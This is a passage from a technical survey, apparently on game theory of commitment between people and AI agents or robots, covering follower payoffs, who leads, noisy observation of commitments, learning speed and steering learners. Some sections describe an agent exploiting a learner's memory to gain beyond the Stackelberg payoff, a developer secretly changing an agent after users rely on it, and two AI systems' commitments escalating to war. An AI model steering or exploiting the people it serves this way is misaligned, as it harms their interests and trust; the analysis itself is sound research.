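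The two games differ in the payoff the follower can guarantee. A person who never relies on the agent gets 1 whatever the agent does. In Conitzer's game, the follower can guarantee only 0.5 against a hostile opponent. Leonardos and Melolidakis point out that the follower in any two-player game never gets less than this guaranteed payoff, because it best-responds to the leader.

They also show that, again leaving aside games with persistent ties, a follower in a two-by-two game does worse than in any Nash equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold. The leader has an action, such as Down, that is worse for it than the other whatever the follower does. A mixture that leaves the follower indifferent gives the leader at least its Nash payoff. The follower's secure payoff is below its Nash payoff. Chicken fails the first condition because neither action is always worse for the leader. The follower's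 payoff of 1 there is poor only compared with the equilibrium in which both randomise, since the follower also gets 1 in the simultaneous equilibrium where the other partner insists.

The follower's payoff may be very low. Suppose that careful work in the quality game also ties up the person's computer, which takes 10 points from the person whether or not they rely on the agent. Because the loss is the same either way, the person's best responses do not change. The agent's payoffs do not change either, so it still commits to careful work half the time. The person now averages −4 instead of 1, though simultaneous play would still have given them 1. If careful work had instead given them 10 extra points, they would have averaged 6.

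Von Stengel and Zamir give a symmetric game with three actions for each player in which the follower's payoff can take any value. Because the game is symmetric, a weaker starting position cannot explain the follower's payoff. Such results are possible because the leader has no reason to consider the follower's payoff except to predict the follower's reply.

Sometimes the leader's self-interest makes both players much better off. In the traveler's dilemma, an airline has lost two identical suitcases, and each owner claims a whole number from 2 to 100. If the claims match, both receive that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower amount, plus 2 for whoever claimed less and minus 2 for whoever claimed more. Each owner does best by claiming one less than the other until the claims reach 2, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 2. Leonardos and Melolidakis calculate that the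 leader's best commitment is to claim 100, 99 or 97 with equal probability. The follower then claims 99, and both average 98⅓. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game (2024)* gives another example of the follower gaining from the leader's best commitment, in a contest where two rivals divide their budgets among several battlefields.

### Choices on a scale

Economists have studied the follower's payoff most closely in duopolies, where two firms each choose a quantity or a price. Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, proved that under three conditions the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would in simultaneous play. The game must be symmetric, it must have only one symmetric Nash equilibrium, and the payoff of a firm that always best-responds must move in one direction as its rival's choice rises.

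In quantity competition, as in von Stackelberg's duopoly, the follower earns less than it would if both firms moved simultaneously. If the price is 1 minus total output and there are no costs, each firm earns 1/9 under simultaneous play. When one firm leads, it earns 1/8 and the follower earns 1/16, so their joint profit falls from 0.222 to 0.188.

Leadership helps the follower when firms compete on price. In an example where firm i charges p_i and earns p_i(1 − p_i + p_j/2), each firm sells more when its rival charges more. If they set prices simultaneously, both charge 0.667 and earn 0.444. If one firm leads, it raises its price to 0.714 because it expects its rival to follow part of the way. The rival charges 0.679, and the leader earns 0.446 while the follower earns 0.460. Both firms would therefore prefer to lead when they compete in quantities and to follow when they compete in prices.

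To see why nothing lies between these outcomes, let F(x) be the most a firm can earn when its rival chooses x. Suppose F rises with x, as it does with prices. If the leader sets a price x above the simultaneous price, the follower earns F(x), which is more than it earned in simultaneous play. The follower's price y is below x, because a firm's best reply matches its rival's price only at the single equilibrium. The leader can therefore earn at most F(y), which is less than F(x). If the leader instead sets x below the simultaneous price, the follower earns less than it did in simultaneous play. The argument reverses when F falls with x, as it does with quantities.

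A person and a robot rarely have the same payoffs, and without that symmetry the follower need not do better than the leader. Whether the follower does better than in simultaneous play still depends on F, provided that simultaneous play has only one equilibrium. A robot that commits to doing less of a shared job lowers the person's best possible payoff, whereas one that commits to a steadier pace may raise it. Designers could therefore check whether a planned commitment would increase the payoff the person gets from their best reply.

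When choices lie on a scale, the leader can also commit only in part, by promising to stay within some range. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, show that the leader is still guaranteed at least its lowest payoff from simultaneous play if the available promises divide the scale into unbroken intervals. With other sets of promises, it may get less.

In one example, a firm that produces x while its rival produces y earns x − xy − 0.6x². In simultaneous play, each firm produces 5/11 and earns about 0.124. If one firm leads, it can promise either to produce between 1/8 and 1/3, or to produce at most 1/8 or at least 1/3. In one equilibrium, a rival who hears the second promise expects the leader to produce 1/8, and so produces so much itself that 1/8 becomes the leader's best remaining choice. To avoid this, the leader makes the first promise, produces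 1/3 and earns about 0.081, less than in simultaneous play.

### Protecting the follower

If neither partner deserves the favourable role more than the other, they can take turns leading. In the battle of the sexes, each then averages 2.5, with no loss in the total. In chicken, each also averages 2.5, which is more than the 2 they get by randomising independently but less than the 3 they would get if both could be trusted to yield.

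People work out turn-taking for themselves. *The Coordination Gap (2026)* describes experiments by Hawkins and Goldstone on a related game, the battle of the exes, in which two players both want the better of two options but must avoid choosing the same one. In one version the players chose simultaneously, and in another they moved gradually towards an option and could watch each other approach. Turn-taking emerged much more often in the second version, and some pairs alternated almost perfectly.

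A machine partner has to recognise the alternating pattern too. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models (2023)* tested language models in a repeated battle of the sexes with several simple partners, including one that alternated as people tend to. GPT-4, now long superseded, coordinated well with partners that always chose the same option but poorly with those that often chose the option with the lower payoff for it. A person who takes turns with such an agent may get less cooperation than one who never gives way.

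Turn-taking can also break down when the relationship is going to end. *How individuals learn to take turns*, which examines a congestion game and the prisoner's dilemma, notes that strict alternation is optimal only if play goes on forever, and that small disturbances can upset it in finite games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the player whose turn it is to lose can always gain in that round by refusing, so a known last round undermines the arrangement. A known last round is less of a problem in the battle of the sexes and chicken, because once the leader has committed in a round, following is the best response even if no further round will come.

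Alternating is less worthwhile when each change of convention takes effort to learn. Suppose each partner loses 5 points at every switch in the battle of the sexes. If they switch every n rounds, each averages 2.5 − 5/n points per round. The partner who would otherwise always follow, earning 2 points a round, then gains from alternating only if the pair keeps each convention for more than 10 rounds. A pair that shares several tasks can avoid these losses by letting each partner lead permanently on some of them.

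An outside option protects a follower by raising the minimum payoff they will accept. Suppose the robot leads in chicken, and the person can take a detour that is worth 1.5 to them and nothing to the robot. If the robot always insists, yielding brings the person only 1, so they take the detour. The robot does better to insist three times in four, which raises the person's average payoff from yielding to 1.5 and gives the robot an average of 3.75. The total is 5.25, up from 5 without the detour, because both now sometimes yield and get 3 each.

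If the detour is worth more than 2 to the person, the robot can no longer get them to yield at the gap. Insisting often enough to make yielding their best reply there would leave them with at most 2, so they would take the detour instead. The robot's best commitment is then to yield every time. As long as the detour is worth less than 4, the person insists and gets 4, while the robot gets 1. A robot that cannot randomise has to give in sooner, as soon as the detour is worth more than 1.

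This works only if the leader knows about the option. A robot that underestimates the appeal of the detour will insist too often and lose the person's company altogether, just as people may stop using a table-carrying robot that insists. A leader will also hold back if it foresees that the person would refuse out of resentment, even when refusing leaves the person worse off.

Payments seem an obvious remedy, but their effect depends on who sets them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study leaders who commit both to a strategy and to paying the follower if a certain outcome occurs. One of their examples is this game:

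| | Follower: Left | Follower: Middle | Follower: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader: Top | −1, 0 | −1, −2 | −1, 0 |
| Leader: Bottom | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

Bottom is always better for the leader, so in simultaneous play the follower chooses Middle, and the leader gets 0 and the follower 2. To get the follower to choose Left, the leader commits to playing Top one time in three, which makes Middle risky, and promises to pay the follower 1 whenever the outcome is Bottom and Left, which makes Left as good as Right. All three replies are now worth 2/3 to the follower. If the follower chooses Left, the leader averages 1/3 after paying. Compared with simultaneous play, the leader gains 1/3, the follower loses 4/3, and the total falls from 2 to 1.

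The follower loses despite being paid because the leader can first make the follower's alternatives worse, and then pays only enough to make the reply it wants as good as those alternatives. When the leader commits to a definite action, the payment is the difference between what the follower would get from its best reply and from the reply the leader wants. In the battle of the sexes that difference is zero, so a leader who gets 3 has no reason to share anything with a follower who gets 2.

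Payments could help the follower if both partners could make binding commitments. In chicken, they could agree that both will yield and that the follower will pay the leader 1.5. The leader would then get 4.5 and the follower 1.5, which is more for each than the 4 and 1 they get when the leader insists. A leader who can only promise payments of its own does better by insisting. If it committed to yielding, it would have to pay the follower 1 not to insist, which would leave it with 2 instead of 4.

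When the agent leads, its designers can influence the outcome more directly, because they choose what it maximises. In the quality game, suppose the agent maximises its original payoff plus w times the person's payoff. Working more carefully lowers the agent's original payoff by half as much as it raises the payoff of a person who relies on it. With any w above one half, the agent therefore commits to careful work every time, and the agent and the person each get an original payoff of 2. In chicken, a robot with w between 0.5 and 1.25 insists only slightly more than half the time. The person still yields, but their average payoff rises from 1 to almost 2, while the robot's original payoff falls by half a point.

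## Theory: who ends up leading, and what happens when commitment is weak

The results so far assume that one partner leads and the other follows. If both can choose when to act, each will compare leading, following, and acting at the same time as its partner. Hamilton and Slutsky set out the standard models of this choice in 1990. *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions* (Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann, 2010) extends one of them, in which each player announces whether it will act early or late and must keep to that announcement. If one acts early and the other late, the early player leads. If both choose the same time, they play simultaneously.

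### Choosing when to act

Let L, F and N be a player's payoffs from leading, following and simultaneous play. A player who expects its partner to wait should act early, because L is normally higher than N. A player who expects its partner to act early should wait only if F is also higher than N. The table applies this test to four games from the previous section. For the battle of the sexes and chicken, N is the payoff when both players randomise.

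| Game | L | F | N | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 3 | 2 | 1.2 | One leads, but it could be either |
| Chicken | 4 | 1 | 2 | Both act early |
| Quantity duopoly | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.111 | Both act early |
| Price duopoly | 0.446 | 0.460 | 0.444 | One leads, but it could be either |

In chicken and the quantity duopoly, both players try to lead, so neither does. However, *Endogenous timing in duopoly* (Fonseca, Müller and Normann, 2005) tested the quantity game in a laboratory and found that a substantial share of participants chose to wait instead. Players who try to lead also risk more than losing the leader's advantage. *The Commitment Races problem* describes a hypothetical case in which two AI systems have each bound themselves to punish bullying, but with slightly different definitions of it, and end up at war when they eventually meet.

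In the price duopoly, each firm would like the other to go first, but if both wait they get only N. The game has two equilibria with a single leader and another in which each firm acts early about 11 per cent of the time, so both wait about 79 per cent of the time.

The model gives a unique leader when only one player gains from following. Suppose a human puts in effort x and a robot puts in effort y. The human's payoff is x(1 + y) − x², and the robot's is 2x + y(1 − x/2) − y². Each benefits from the other's effort, but the human's best response is to work harder when the robot does, while the robot's is to ease off when the human works harder.

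| | Human's payoff | Robot's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous play | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| Robot leads | 0.72 | 1.61 |
| Human leads | 0.45 | 1.32 |

A robot that leads works harder than in simultaneous play to draw more effort from the human, and both gain. A human who leads works less so the robot will make up the difference, and the robot loses. The robot therefore acts early whatever the human does, and the human waits. Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann prove that this pattern is general when both players benefit from each other's actions, or both suffer from them, provided that each version of the game has a single equilibrium. Each player's payoff must also move in only one direction as the partner's action rises. *Endogenous Timing in Two-Player Games* (Amir, 1995) shows by counterexample that predictions about the order of moves can fail without this condition.

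### Committing without knowing whether the partner will

In Hamilton and Slutsky's other model, each player either commits to a particular action early or waits, with no announcement beforehand. Players learn only afterwards whether their partner committed early.

This uncertainty matters even when interests coincide. Van Damme and Hurkens (1993), in *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing*, study a game in which two players each get 2 from coordinating on one convention and 1 from coordinating on another. A single leader would choose the better convention. But when either player may commit, it is also an equilibrium for both to commit early to the worse one. A player who expects its partner to do this can do no better than match it, and committing early avoids the risk that both wait and then choose different conventions. In another equilibrium, the players randomise and get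 14/15 on average, less than the 1 they would get from the worse convention.

One weakness of the bad equilibrium is that if both players were sure they would use the worse convention after waiting, neither would have reason to commit to it early, and each could safely commit to the better one. But van Damme and Hurkens found that several standard ways of ruling out implausible equilibria do not remove the bad outcome. They had to use more restrictive concepts, which treat an equilibrium as the end point of a process of adjustment.

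### Why the low-cost firm leads

When interests differ, committing early is risky because the partner may also commit instead of waiting. Van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, use this risk to predict which of two firms will lead in a quantity duopoly. For example, suppose the price starts 10 above the high-cost firm's unit cost and 12 above the low-cost firm's, and falls by one with each unit sold. Each firm can either wait or commit to the quantity it would produce as leader, which is 4 for the high-cost firm and 7 for the low-cost firm. The high-cost firm's profit is listed first.

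| | Low-cost firm: commit | Low-cost firm: wait |
|---|---|---|
| High-cost firm: commit | −4, 7 | 8, 16 |
| High-cost firm: wait | 2.25, 24.5 | 7.11, 21.78 |

By committing, the high-cost firm gains 0.89 if its rival waits but loses 6.25 if its rival also commits. It should therefore commit only if it is at least 88 per cent sure that the low-cost firm will wait. The low-cost firm would gain 2.72 or lose 9 in the same two cases, so it needs to be only 77 per cent sure that the high-cost firm will wait.

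Harsanyi and Selten's criterion of risk dominance predicts that players who are unsure which equilibrium to expect will settle on the less risky one. In a game with two choices for each player, this is the equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. The product is about 17 when the low-cost firm leads and 8 when the high-cost firm leads, so the low-cost firm should lead. Van Damme and Hurkens prove, with a much longer calculation, that this also holds when the firms may commit to any quantity. In this duopoly, total profit is also higher when the low-cost firm leads, at 26.75 compared with 24.

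Risk dominance may describe how players learn as well as how they reason. According to Garrido-Merchán, noisy learners who adapt independently tend towards the risk-dominant equilibrium even when another equilibrium has higher payoffs.

However, the prediction depends on the timetable. If the firms have two opportunities to commit instead of one, the low-cost firm can let the first pass because it expects to lead at the second. The high-cost firm can then commit at the first without risk, and it does so to prevent its rival from leading. A third opportunity reverses the result again. Van Damme and Hurkens take this as a sign that such timetables are a poor model of commitment. Von Stackelberg thought that theory could not determine in general which firm would lead, although in one numerical example he favoured the firm that would lose less if both tried to lead.

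### A human and an agent with different stakes

The same calculation can be applied to a human and an agent, though van Damme and Hurkens did not do so. Suppose each partner in the battle of the sexes can either commit to its favourite convention or wait. If both wait, they play simultaneously and average 1.2 points each. If both commit, they are stuck with different conventions, so the person loses 4 points in time and frustration and the agent gets 0.

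Either partner gains 1.8 by committing if the other waits. If the other commits, the person loses 6 by committing too instead of following, which would bring 2, while the agent loses only 2. The person should therefore commit only if the agent is more than 77 per cent likely to wait, while the agent's threshold is only 53 per cent. Multiplying what each partner would lose by switching alone gives 10.8 when the agent leads and 3.6 when the person leads, so the model predicts that the agent will lead. The same reasoning strongly favours a robot that loses nothing by standing in a doorway.

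The prediction that the agent will lead gives no reason to think that it should. Unlike in the duopoly, the total here is 5 whoever leads. The designers can also change the prediction by changing how many points the agent loses in a clash. If the agent loses more than 4, the human-led equilibrium becomes the less risky one.

The argument assumes that each partner knows what the other stands to lose. A newcomer may not know that delay doesn't matter to the robot, and may refuse to give way until being blocked at a few doorways teaches them this. An agent with a fixed program doesn't weigh the risk when it meets the person, because its developer has already made the commitment. The person can respond to that commitment only after noticing it.

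### When the follower may misread the commitment

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight chance of misreading the leader's action eliminates the advantage of leading. The Up-and-Down game from the first section illustrates the argument, because it has the same best responses as Bagwell's own example. With the leader's payoff first, Up pays (1, 1) if the follower goes Left and (3, 0) if the follower goes Right, while Down pays (0, 0) and (2, 1). Committing to Down brings the leader 2 instead of 1 if the follower sees it clearly. Now suppose that the follower misreads the leader's action with a small probability ε. If neither player randomises, the argument runs as follows:

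1. Suppose that in equilibrium the leader always chooses Down.
2. The follower knows this, and so treats any sign of Up as a misreading and goes Right whatever it sees.
3. The leader's choice then has no effect on the follower, so the leader does better with Up, which pays 3 instead of 2. Always choosing Down is therefore not an equilibrium.
4. If the leader always chooses Up, the follower always goes Left, and the leader has no reason to change. This is the outcome of simultaneous play.

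The size of ε does not matter, because a follower who is certain of the leader's choice learns nothing from even an excellent signal.

Van Damme and Hurkens replied in 1997, in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, that the conclusion depends on excluding randomised strategies. When the noise is small, there is always a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome. In the Up-and-Down game, the leader chooses Down with probability 1 − ε. A sign of Up is then equally likely to be a real Up or a misread Down, so the follower is indifferent between its two replies. It goes Right after every sign of Down, and after a sign of Up it goes Right with probability

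(1 − 4ε) / (2 − 4ε).

This probability makes Up and Down equally good for the leader, so the leader is willing to randomise. The occasional Up gives the follower a reason to pay attention to the signal. The leader averages 1.99 with an error rate of 1 per cent and about 1.88 with 10 per cent. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) shows that this equilibrium disappears once the error rate exceeds 25 per cent. At 25 per cent the leader still averages 1.5, but above that only the simultaneous outcome remains, which is worth 1 to the leader.

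Below that error rate, both kinds of equilibrium exist, and theorists disagree about which to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens's selection theory picks the mixed equilibrium. In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, Oechssler and Schlag (1997) find that most of the learning processes they study can lead to the simultaneous outcome, and many typically do. The exception is a process in which players adjust continuously and know exactly how common each strategy is among their opponents. When the noise is small, this process leads close to the Stackelberg outcome from almost any starting point. Players in Huck and Müller's (1998) laboratory experiment, reported in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, also moved towards the Stackelberg outcome. For games with more than two players, *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows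 that, barring special coincidences in the payoffs, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation survives approximately when the noise is small.

The problem is less serious when the leader is not tempted to deviate. In the common-payoff game with conventions worth 10 and 7, a leader who has chosen A has no reason to switch secretly to B. But noise can still let the worse convention persist, because a follower who is certain of B will dismiss every sign of A as an error. A little doubt is enough to prevent this. If the follower initially gives A a 1 per cent chance and misreads 1 per cent of actions, one sign of A raises that chance to 50 per cent. Matching A is worthwhile above 41 per cent, so the follower switches at once.

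Observation may also take effort. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if observing the leader's action reduces the follower's payoff even slightly, then in many standard games the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the follower could not observe it at all. A follower who is certain what the leader will do has no reason to check, so the leader has no reason to keep to the plan. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational, as in quantal response. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) also finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves this value when the follower can choose how precise a signal to acquire.

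### Committing to part of a choice

Many commitments only narrow the leader's options. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Commitment*, give the example of a fishing company whose rivals can see how many boats it has sent out. The rivals know the most it can catch, but not how much it will catch. In the paper's model, the leader commits to one set of actions from a menu of sets. The leader and follower then act simultaneously, with the leader restricted to the chosen set.

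The leader can never do better than with full commitment. With partial commitment, as the previous section explained, its payoff cannot fall below its lowest payoff from simultaneous play if the possible promises divide the scale into unbroken intervals. This guarantee no longer holds if the promises overlap. In one example, two firms with complementary production choose locations on a line from 0 to 1, and each wants to be near the other. The leader gets 0.5 with either full commitment or none. Suppose instead that it can promise only to stay at or below 0.75, or to stay at or above 0.25. After the first promise, the follower may go to 1 and expect the leader to come as close as it can, which is 0.75. After the second, the follower may go to 0 and expect the leader at 0.25. The leader gets about 0.34 in both cases, so switching promises does not help it, while the follower gets about 0.53.

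The choice of menu can matter a great deal to the follower. The table uses the earlier duopoly, in which a firm earns x − xy − 0.6x² when it produces x and its rival produces y.

| What the leader can promise | Leader produces | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any exact quantity | 1 | 0.400 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| The follower's preferred menu | 0.28 | 0.064 | 0.217 |

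Under the follower's preferred menu, the leader can promise to produce a positive quantity up to 5/18 (about 0.28), or promise to produce either nothing or more than 5/18. The leader avoids the second promise because the follower may then expect it to produce zero, the smallest quantity allowed, and respond by producing a large quantity. The leader therefore makes the first promise and produces 5/18. This result depends on the follower expecting zero after the second promise. If both firms expected the simultaneous outcome instead, the leader would make the second promise and earn 0.124.

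These examples suggest some caution about partial guarantees for agents. A robot that promises to stay below a certain speed has narrowed its options, but the person still has to guess what it will do within the limit. According to Bizzotto and colleagues, adding promises to a menu does not hurt the leader, but replacing a broad promise with several narrower ones can. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) considers another form, where the follower can observe some aspects of the leader's behaviour but not others. For example, a person may see that a delivery robot always stops at doorways without knowing how it chooses its route.

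### The credibility of an agent's commitment

Once a robot is running a fixed program, neither the robot nor the person working with it can easily revoke the program, but the developer often can. *A Continuum of Commitment* (Weber, 2014) models a leader who announces an action, may change it later at a cost, and chooses in advance how high that cost will be. In the Up-and-Down game, a leader who has announced Down gains 1 by switching to Up after the follower has gone Right, so any switching cost above 1 makes the announcement credible.

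When a person uses an agent repeatedly, the developer's temptation to change it depends on how quickly the person notices. Suppose the developer secretly changes the agent from Down to Up, and the person takes five rounds to notice. The agent gets 1 extra point in each of those rounds. The person then goes Left, and the agent gets 1 point a round instead of 2. If future rounds count as much as present ones, the agent gains overall only when fewer than ten rounds remain after the update. Clear notices of changes would shorten the delay and so reduce the temptation. But a developer pays for an update once and may collect the gain from every user, so an expense that would deter a developer with one robot in use may not deter one with a million.

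The person also has to work out what the program does, and few users could do so by reading it. They can judge it by its record, but some policies are much easier to recognise this way than others. In the quality game, an agent is worth relying on if it works carefully more than half the time. Suppose the agent is careful 51 per cent of the time, and the person inspects 25 finished tasks. There is a 46 per cent chance that fewer than half were done carefully, in which case the person may stop relying on the agent. If the agent is careful 60 per cent of the time, the chance is 15 per cent, and at 80 per cent it is below one in a thousand. An agent that people judge by its record therefore has a reason to work carefully well over half the time, even if a leader in the theoretical model would not. A promise to be careful every time is easier still to check, because a single careless task disproves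 it.

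## Theory: how learning speed decides who leads in repeated play

A partner can become the leader without promising anything, by changing more slowly than the other. Suppose an office assistant changes its filing system once a month, while its user can change habits every day. The user settles on a best response well before the next change, so the assistant's results depend mostly on that response and hardly at all on the user's earlier habits. If the assistant's designers anticipate this response when choosing each change, the assistant is in the position of a Stackelberg leader.

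### Slowness and anticipation

In the earlier duopoly, the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. Suppose both firms produce 1/3, the simultaneous quantity, and earn 0.111 each. The slower firm then tries 0.40. Its profit first falls to 0.107, then rises to 0.120 once the rival cuts its output to its best response, 0.30. If the slower firm compares profits before the rival adjusts, it goes back to 1/3. If it waits for the rival to settle before each comparison, it keeps raising output until it reaches 0.5, the leader's quantity, and earns 0.125. It can do this without knowing the rival's payoffs.

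A slow partner that doesn't wait or plan ahead gains no such advantage. Many learning algorithms follow their own gradient, making small changes that would raise the learner's payoff if the partner did not change. Two such learners come to rest only where neither can gain from a small change. At those points each learner's step is zero, and the learning rate only multiplies the step. Changing the speeds therefore does not move the resting points, as Chasnov and colleagues note. In their game, where a person chooses h and a machine chooses m, two gradient learners can rest only at the Nash equilibrium, with both numbers at −0.2. To reach the human-led equilibrium at 0.2, the person has to take into account that m changes with h, which participants in the experiments seem to have done when the machine adapted fast.

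Speed alone can still decide which of several equilibria a pair reaches. In the battle of the sexes, convention A pays the human 3 and the agent 2, and convention B pays the human 2 and the agent 3. Suppose each starts by choosing its own favourite 80 per cent of the time. Each then does better by shifting towards the other's favourite. The human stops shifting once the agent chooses A more than 40 per cent of the time, and the agent stops once the human chooses B more than 40 per cent of the time. If the agent learns faster, it passes 40 per cent A before the human passes 40 per cent B, so the human turns back towards A and the pair settles there. The slower learner gets its favourite convention, although neither has planned ahead.

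Biologists call this the Red King effect, in which the slower-evolving of two cooperating species gets the larger share of the benefits. In the Red Queen effect, the faster-evolving species gets the larger share. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) found that either can occur in its model, depending on how the species reward each other and on differences in their payoffs or numbers of partners.

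Programmers can also build anticipation into a learning algorithm. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two examples. LOLA (2018) uses a model of the opponent to account for how its own actions will change the opponent's next update. M-FOS (2022) learns to influence the opponent's learning without such a model.

### Classifiers and the people they judge

Strategic classification is the study of people who change their behaviour to get a better result from an algorithm, as when loan applicants open several credit cards to raise their credit scores. Researchers usually assume that the decision-maker leads by publishing a rule and that people follow. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) argues that the order depends on who updates more often. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers adapt to it. But if the company retrains the filter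 every few hours and spammers revise their emails once a week, the spammers lead because their emails determine the next filter. Some ride-share drivers have exploited a fast algorithm in this way by logging off together until the apparent shortage pushed up fares.

In the paper's model, the slower side updates once per period and the faster side updates many times. A slow decision-maker tries slightly different rules, waits for people to respond and moves towards the rules that work better. Its average loss approaches the loss it would have as Stackelberg leader if the loss after people have responded is a convex function of the rule. Convexity ensures that the decision-maker cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the global one. A fast decision-maker only has to fit the current data well in each period. The outcome then approaches the equilibrium in which people lead, if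 people learn from what happens after the decision-maker has reacted.

The approach can be slow. The proven bound on the slow decision-maker's average shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of periods, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many periods. Zrnic and colleagues ran their simulations for 50,000 periods, which would take more than 900 years at one period a week. However, the benefit of one order of play over the other generally appeared before play had settled.

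Both sides can prefer that people lead. In a simple version of the paper's linear regression example, a decision-maker predicts an outcome by multiplying one feature by a weight. Without manipulation, the best weight is 1. People want high predictions and can raise their feature by up to 2 units. In the table, the extra loss is the decision-maker's prediction loss minus the part caused by unavoidable noise.

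| | Feature raised by | Weight | People's gain | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| People lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the rule is fixed, more manipulation always benefits people, so they raise the feature as much as they can. The decision-maker foresees this and gives the feature little weight. When people lead instead, they foresee how manipulation will affect the weight and manipulate less, which leaves both sides better off. If people could raise the feature by at most 1 unit, it would make no difference who led.

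This example has two weaknesses. First, the prediction formula has no constant term, which the decision-maker could have used to subtract a shift common to everyone. This matters less in the paper's second example, logistic regression, where only people with a negative label can manipulate and both sides again do at least as well when people lead. Second, people have to hold back together, because a single applicant among thousands barely affects the weight and gains by manipulating more. This problem doesn't arise with a personal assistant, because it learns from one person alone.

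The designers of an assistant can choose how quickly it adapts, and so who leads. An assistant whose behaviour stays fixed between yearly releases is slower than the user, while one that updates a profile of the user after every session is faster. But the user may also choose when to adapt. Zrnic and colleagues warn that if both sides want to lead, each may slow down to do so, and this "might prevent any interaction at all".

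### Leading a partner who learns from experience

A person who adapts by trial and error seldom reaches an exact best response, so theorists use a weaker standard called no regret. Regret is the total payoff the learner's best fixed action would have earned over all rounds so far, minus the total the learner actually earned. A learner meets the standard if any positive regret per round shrinks towards zero, so that its average payoff comes to match or exceed that of its best fixed action.

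Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a partner playing against a no-regret learner can secure an average payoff as close as it likes to the Stackelberg leader's payoff. They assume that the learner has no action it could always do as well without. The leader only has to keep playing a commitment that makes the desired reply strictly best. Every other reply then adds to the learner's regret, so a no-regret learner can choose such replies in only a vanishing share of rounds.

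The quality game from the section on the follower's payoff shows how this works. Careful work gives the agent and the person 2 each if the person relies on it, and 0 and 1 if the person works alone. Careless work gives them 3 and 0 if the person relies on it, and 1 each if the person works alone. Suppose the agent chooses at random each round and works carefully 51 per cent of the time. The person then averages 1.02 a round by relying on the agent and 1 by working alone, so a person who learns from experience comes to rely on it almost every round. The agent then averages 2.49 a round. As in the one-shot game, the person gains almost nothing from the agent's leadership.

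The agent can lead here without announcing anything or being believed, because the person responds to its record. But with such a thin margin, the record takes a long time to change what the person does. Suppose the person's total regret after T rounds is at most √T, or 100 points after 10,000 rounds. The person loses only 0.02 points in each round of working alone, so the limit allows up to 5,000 such rounds, and the agent might average only 1.49. If the agent is careful 60 per cent of the time, the person loses 0.2 points in each such round, so the limit allows only 500 of them and the agent averages at least 2.30. An agent that expects a short relationship should therefore offer the person a larger margin.

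The guarantee weakens when there are several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which a player facing two no-regret learners gets strictly less than the Stackelberg payoff. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that no regret may also be the wrong standard when people have an enormous range of options.

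### Exploiting a learner's memory

Deng and colleagues also found that a partner who plans ahead cannot get more than the Stackelberg payoff from a no-regret learner in games of pure conflict or when the learner has only two actions. The agent can therefore get at most 2.5 in the quality game. When the learner has three actions, the planner can sometimes get more than the Stackelberg payoff. The following game is a version of their example, with the planner's payoff first.

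| | Learner: Left | Learner: Middle | Learner: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner: Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Planner: Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

No commitment, randomised or not, brings the planner more than 0 a round. But suppose the learner always picks the action that would have earned it the most so far, and the game lasts 2,000 rounds. The planner can proceed as follows:

1. For 1,000 rounds, the planner chooses Top. The learner chooses Left and collects 100 points, while the planner gets nothing.
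2. The planner switches to Bottom. The learner stays with Left for about 100 more rounds, until Left has lost its 100-point lead.
3. For the last 900 rounds, the learner chooses Right, because Middle is still paying off the 1,000 points it would have lost in the first half. The planner gets 2 points each time.

The planner averages 0.9 a round and the learner finishes with about zero. No single action would have earned the learner more than zero over the whole game, so it has no regret. But it would have finished with 1,100 points by switching to Middle at the halfway point. Many standard no-regret algorithms are smoothed versions of this learner's rule, which theorists call mean-based learning.

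A stricter standard, called no swap regret, protects the learner. For each action, the learner checks whether another would have done better in the rounds where it used that action. The learner in the example fails this test because Middle would have earned 900 more points than Right in the last 900 rounds. Deng and colleagues proved that no opponent can average more than the Stackelberg payoff in the long run against a learner that passes.

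Such a learner can still end up as the follower. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) studies two partners who both use no-swap-regret algorithms. It proves that in almost all games without a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, at least one partner would gain a fixed amount per round if it stopped learning and played its Stackelberg commitment. The exceptions include zero-sum games, where commitment brings no advantage. An algorithm that protects its user against every opponent may therefore be a poor choice against one known to adapt.

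### Steering a partner whose payoffs are unknown

These strategies assume that the planner knows the learner's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, proved that without this knowledge the planner cannot in general guarantee itself the Stackelberg payoff. They constructed two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the planner uses, some no-regret learner will keep the planner a fixed amount per round below the Stackelberg payoff in one of the two games, even if the planner knows it is playing one of them.

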